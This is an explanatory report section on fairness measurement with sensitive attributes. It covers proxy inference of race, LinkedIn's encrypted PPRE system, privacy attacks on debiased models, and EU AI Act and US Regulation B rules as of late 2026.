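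The number of groups also grows quickly when attributes are combined. Two genders, five ethnic groups and three age bands give 30 combinations, so having 100 surgeons in each would require 3,000 labelled surgeons. Doing the same for all 28 occupations would require 84,000 labelled people. If there were no gaps, testing all 30 groups at the 5% level would still produce 1.5 false alarms on average.

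Merging groups gives each group more labelled examples but can hide low accuracy on one of the original groups. In the CivilComments experiments of *Just Train Twice*, Group DRO was trained with labels that recorded only whether a comment mentioned any of eight identities. Its worst-group accuracy was 69.9% when the researchers scored each identity separately, hardly better than the 69.3% for Just Train Twice, which used no group labels in training. LaBonte and colleagues merged the identities for scoring too, and in their comparison Group DRO reached 80.4%. The training runs differed, so merging may not account for the whole difference.

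A proxy can reduce the number of people who need to be asked. If half of the people it places in the 5% subgroup really belong there, asking 200 of them would find about 100 members, whereas a random sample would need 2,000 people. But the members it misses may be treated differently from those it finds, so the sample must also include people from the other predicted groups, and the estimate must give more weight to those who were less likely to be asked.

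## Privacy and law when attributes are inferred instead of collected

To label even a few hundred people, a developer has to ask them about a sensitive attribute or infer it from other data. Advocates of proxies often cite the fact that nobody has to disclose anything as an advantage, and Zhu and colleagues call weak proxies "preferable" partly for this reason. This argument depends on three assumptions that are only partly true: that guessing is less intrusive than asking, that a weak proxy reveals little about any individual, and that a vector without categories reveals nothing.

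### What a proxy reveals about a person

A company that predicts ethnicity from names and addresses uses data it already has, and avoids building up a file of accurate answers that someone could steal or later misuse. But people can't refuse an inference they don't know about, as they could refuse to answer a question. Someone who has kept their ethnicity off a job site has not agreed to let the site guess it, and can't correct a wrong guess.

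A proxy that is weak overall can still be accurate for some people. A name classifier that is right 70% of the time may be almost always right about people with distinctive surnames. Combining weak proxies can also improve accuracy. Zhu and colleagues' correction method uses three independent proxies. If each is right 70% of the time and the two groups are equally large, they are right 93% of the time when all three agree. The correction depends on this independence, which also makes it easier to infer individuals' sensitive attributes.

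Deliberate random noise protects people's privacy better than a classifier's ordinary errors. If a survey tool reverses one stored answer in five at random, nobody who sees a single answer can be sure it is real. A name classifier with the same 20% error rate gives little protection to a person whose name it nearly always classifies correctly, and anyone who knows the name can repeat the inference.

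Vector proxies have a better claim to privacy, because a method such as H-SAL never creates a record that someone is a woman or lives in India. But the vector still contains that information. Probes partly recovered it from the Stack Exchange profiles, and an employee with the vectors and some labelled examples could do the same. A profile may also mention a religion or an illness that the developer never meant to study. The main advantage is that the developer can delete the vectors after learning the erasure.

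Inference also works unevenly. Gautam and colleagues found that name-based tools misclassify some ethnic groups far more often than others, and the Stack Exchange experiment had to leave out everyone with an empty profile. People whose names don't indicate a group also make gaps look smaller. In the earlier example where decisions depended only on real group membership, probabilities of 80% and 20% shrank the weighted estimate of a 10-point gap to 3.6 points. If half of the people instead had names that gave a 50% probability, the estimate would be only 1.8 points.

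### Asking people directly

Voluntary self-identification avoids most of these problems. People know what they are disclosing, can decline, and can describe themselves in ways that can't be inferred from a surname table. But the people who answer may differ from those who don't.

At LinkedIn, for example, only about 6% of US members have answered a voluntary survey on race and other attributes, Osoba, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*. In an internal analysis of respondents, 34.6% of White members and 33.4% of Black members held senior roles. An estimate for a random sample of US members, with race inferred from surnames and locations, gave 23.3% and 21.9%. The researchers attribute the different levels to the different populations. The gap between White and Black members was similar in both, at 1.2 and 1.4 percentage points,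 but this only weakly supports either figure because the gap based on inferred race may be too small.

Collecting more responses does not correct for selective response. If 6% of a group answers and a model correctly identifies 80% of those who do, its true positive rate for the whole group could be anywhere from 5% to 99%, depending on how many of the people who didn't answer it correctly identifies. At that response rate, the range is the same for 600 respondents as for 600,000. LinkedIn tried to correct for selective response statistically by estimating how likely each member was to respond. According to Osoba and colleagues, the direction of the bias was estimated correctly, but its size was hard to estimate, and each AI system would have needed its own correction. A smaller random sample with a high response rate would be more useful for checking a proxy.

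### LinkedIn's system for measuring racial disparities

LinkedIn now uses a system called Privacy-Preserving Probabilistic Race/Ethnicity Estimation (PPRE), which combines the survey answers with BISG, the standard method for estimating race from a surname and location. It divides the work between a fairness team and the product team whose model is under test:

1. The fairness team randomly changes some of the survey answers. It then calculates BISG probabilities for six racial and ethnic categories, combines the two sources, and slightly lowers the highest probabilities.
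2. It encrypts the member IDs and the probabilities, sends them to the product team, and deletes its readable copy. The product team encrypts the IDs a second time, shuffles the rows and sends them back.
3. The product team encrypts its own member IDs and test values, such as whether the model wrongly flagged each person, and sends them to the fairness team, which adds the second layer of encryption to the IDs.
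4. The order of the two encryptions makes no difference, so each member now has the same scrambled ID in both tables. The fairness team uses these IDs to join the tables and then deletes them.
5. The fairness team decrypts the race probabilities, which no longer have IDs attached, and uses them to weight the encrypted test values. The encryption allows it to add these values and multiply them by known numbers without reading them.
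6. The product team decrypts only the totals and divides them to get an average for each group.

Neither team ever has a readable table that links a member's identity, race probabilities and test results. The system destroys its encryption keys after each session, and its rules require legal approval and set a minimum group size. But the fairness team briefly has a readable table of member IDs and race probabilities. Even after that table is deleted, anyone who has the members' names and locations can recalculate the BISG part of those probabilities, because the census tables are public. PPRE therefore protects survey answers and test results much better than it protects members from having their race inferred.

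#### What the protections cost in accuracy

The encryption itself adds almost no error. In a test on 40,000 artificial search queries, the encrypted calculation matched the known values to within 0.0003. But the test can't show whether the race estimates are good enough, because Osoba and colleagues made race unrelated to the outcomes.

The random changes to survey answers follow a rule called local differential privacy. With k categories and a privacy setting ε, the system keeps the true answer with probability

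$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+k-1}$$

and otherwise picks one of the other categories at random. Smaller values of ε give more privacy. LinkedIn uses ε = 4.5 with six categories, so it changes 5.26% of answers. Any stored answer is then about 90 times as likely to come from someone who really gave it as from someone who gave a particular other answer. Osoba and colleagues place this ε at the high end of the range that researchers consider strong protection on its own, and they combine it with the other safeguards.

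Even this small amount of noise makes the stored answers less reliable for small groups. If 60% of respondents belong to a category, 99% of the stored answers in that category are genuine. The share falls to 91% for a category with 10% of respondents and to 48% for one with 1%, because more of the stored answers come from people outside the category whose answers were changed. An analyst who knows the noise rate can correct for this on average, but the corrected estimate for a small group is less precise.

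Lowering the highest probabilities makes it harder to tell survey answers from BISG estimates. It affects BISG estimates above 82.5%, which about a tenth of members have and which are the most informative for measuring a gap. Osoba and colleagues don't report how much the noise and this adjustment change the measured disparities.

Using inferred race probably reduces accuracy more than either protection does. PPRE's weighted averages understate a gap when race affects outcomes beyond what surname and location predict, and the researchers warn that members with uninformative names pull the estimated gaps towards zero. Using less personal data would also have a drawback. When the researchers replaced location with first names, the probabilities matched the survey answers slightly better overall but were worse for smaller groups.

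#### Two production results

The first published result is for a system that ranks members. The test checks whether the lower of two neighbouring candidates in a ranked list later turns out to be the better match. If this happens regularly when the lower candidate belongs to a particular group, the system is underrating that group. LinkedIn compared Black, Hispanic and Native American members with everyone else and found no significant sign of underrating in the top six ranks.

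The second result is for a system that recommends items to members. Its ranking quality did not differ significantly between the six racial and ethnic categories. But every category scored below 80% of the average for the full test population, so the measured members were probably unusual. Osoba and colleagues suspect location limits are responsible. BISG works only for the US, and LinkedIn also excludes residents of some US states because of local privacy laws.

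These results are weak evidence that the systems are fair. LinkedIn reports a disparity only if the groups' confidence intervals don't overlap. For two independent and equally precise estimates, this requires a gap about 41% larger than a standard significance test does. The intervals also ignore errors in the race estimates. The paper doesn't give the measured gaps or the interval widths, so readers can't tell how large a disparity the tests could have missed.

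PPRE shows that a company can run such measurements without keeping a permanent table of members' races. The main practical burden was testing the two-team software, which took at least ten times as much engineering effort as testing a comparable single-team system.

### Whether fairness interventions expose training data

A debiased model may itself create privacy risks. In a membership inference attack, an attacker uses a model's outputs to work out whether a particular person was in its training data. In an attribute inference attack, the attacker tries to recover a sensitive attribute from the model's outputs or internal vectors, which is the same problem as leakage.

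Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy*, tested both kinds of attack on more than 400 models, using five fairness methods and three sets of face photographs. The biased training data had nine majority-group examples for every minority-group example. Existing attacks usually worked less well after debiasing. The researchers attribute this to the fairness methods, which removed some of the sensitive information and made the models less confident about most of their training examples. An earlier study by Chang and Shokri, mainly of decision trees, had found the opposite.

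Part of this apparent safety came from weak attacks. For a yes-or-no task, the existing attacks did little more than apply a cut-off to the model's score. Tian and colleagues then designed attacks that compare the original model with the debiased one. Debiasing changes scores differently for majority training examples, minority training examples, and people outside the training data. Attacks that used these differences were better at identifying training examples and at inferring attributes.

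An attacker needs outputs from both models to do this. The risk is therefore greatest when a company replaces a public model with a debiased version and the old model is still available, or someone has saved its outputs. The experiments used data with recorded attributes, so it is unknown whether training with a proxy would reduce the risk.

### The law as of December 2026

EU law covers the processing of especially sensitive data in general, while US credit law mainly limits what lenders may ask applicants and how they may treat them.

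| Rule | Collecting | Inferring | Using in decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for sensitive data such as ethnic origin | Allowed for detecting and correcting bias, under strict conditions | Not mentioned, but probably under the same conditions | No general permission |
| US Regulation B, most consumer loans | Lenders may not ask, with exceptions such as self-tests | No specific ban | Lenders may not discriminate by race or sex |
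| US Regulation B, many home loans | Lenders must ask | No specific ban | Lenders may not discriminate by race or sex |

#### The European Union

EU data protection law gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not among them, so a developer who only wants to compare men and women faces fewer restrictions. Article 10(5) of the original AI Act let providers of high-risk AI systems process special-category data to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deleted that paragraph and moved the permission to a new Article 4a. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026.

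Article 4a extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. For these, the suspected bias must be likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination. The extension doesn't require them to look for bias. Processing must be "strictly necessary" in every case. The National Law Review reported that EU data protection authorities had asked lawmakers to keep this limit.

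A developer may use special-category data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, can't be used effectively instead. Good results with profile text could therefore weaken the case for collecting ethnicity to learn an erasure. The case for collecting it to check the result is stronger, because a developer can't tell from a vector alone which group has the higher error rate.

The developer must also delete the data once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. This requirement is easier to meet with a method that learns a projection and then runs without the attribute than with a model that needs each person's ethnicity for every prediction. Other parties must not have access to the data, which complicates outside audits. PPRE's separation of roles would help limit access within a company, although LinkedIn built it for the US.

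Article 4a refers to "processing" and does not mention inferred data. A predicted ethnicity is still information about an identifiable person's ethnic origin, so a developer can't safely assume that predicting it avoids the rules. It is less clear whether the rules cover a profile-text vector with no assigned category. The article gives no general permission to use ethnicity in decisions about individuals. Even if a separate threshold for each group counted as bias correction, it would have to comply with discrimination law.

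Explicit consent is another possible legal basis under EU data protection law, so a voluntary survey doesn't necessarily depend on Article 4a. Finding ethnic categories that are comparable across countries may be harder than finding a legal basis. Osoba and colleagues point out that the ethnic distinctions relevant to disadvantage vary between EU countries, and that Europe has no equivalent of the standard US census categories.

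#### US credit rules

Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main US federal law against discrimination in lending. Within that regulation, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* generally bars lenders from asking about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. For many home loans, however, lenders must ask about race, ethnicity and sex so that regulators can monitor lending.

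A lender may also ask in order to test its own compliance with the law. It must tell applicants that answering is voluntary, explain why it is asking, and state that it may not discriminate based on their answer or their refusal to give one. If an applicant declines to answer, the lender may still infer the answer from their appearance or surname, as long as it has warned them that it plans to. This section does not specifically prohibit a lender from estimating race with BISG.

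Separate rules govern the use of this information in decisions. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, a lender may consider information it has obtained as long as it does not use it to discriminate on a prohibited basis. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.6* bars a lender from evaluating creditworthiness with information it may use only for a self-test. A lender can therefore use self-test answers to check a credit model, but using them to set a different threshold for each group would clearly make them part of the evaluation. It is less clear how the rule applies to a model that uses such answers in training but not when evaluating applicants.

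In 2026 the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A policy has a disparate impact when it doesn't refer to race or sex but still harms one group disproportionately, without a sufficient business reason. Regulation B had recognised this form of discrimination since 1977, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), which opposes the change. An executive order of April 2025 had told federal agencies to remove it from their rules and enforcement. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) reported the final rule on 21 April, and the amended regulation states that the Act does not provide for this "effects test". The change took effect on 21 July, according to the Federal Reserve's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau’s Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*.

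The amendment doesn't prohibit lenders from measuring disparities, but it weakens their legal incentive to do so. It also limits one of the few ways lenders could take group membership into account. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) explains that lenders may no longer run certain special-purpose credit programmes that address racial and other disparities. This is a press release from the NCLC, which represents two organisations that sued the CFPB on 29 October. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes their suit as the second challenge, and neither challenge appears to have produced a ruling by early December.

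From 1 January 2028, a rule that the CFPB (2026) published in May will require covered lenders to ask small businesses about the race, ethnicity and sex of their main owners. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that the rule took effect on 30 June 2026 and narrows the earlier data requirements.

State law may still require lenders to address disparities. New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule, but the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike it down, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).
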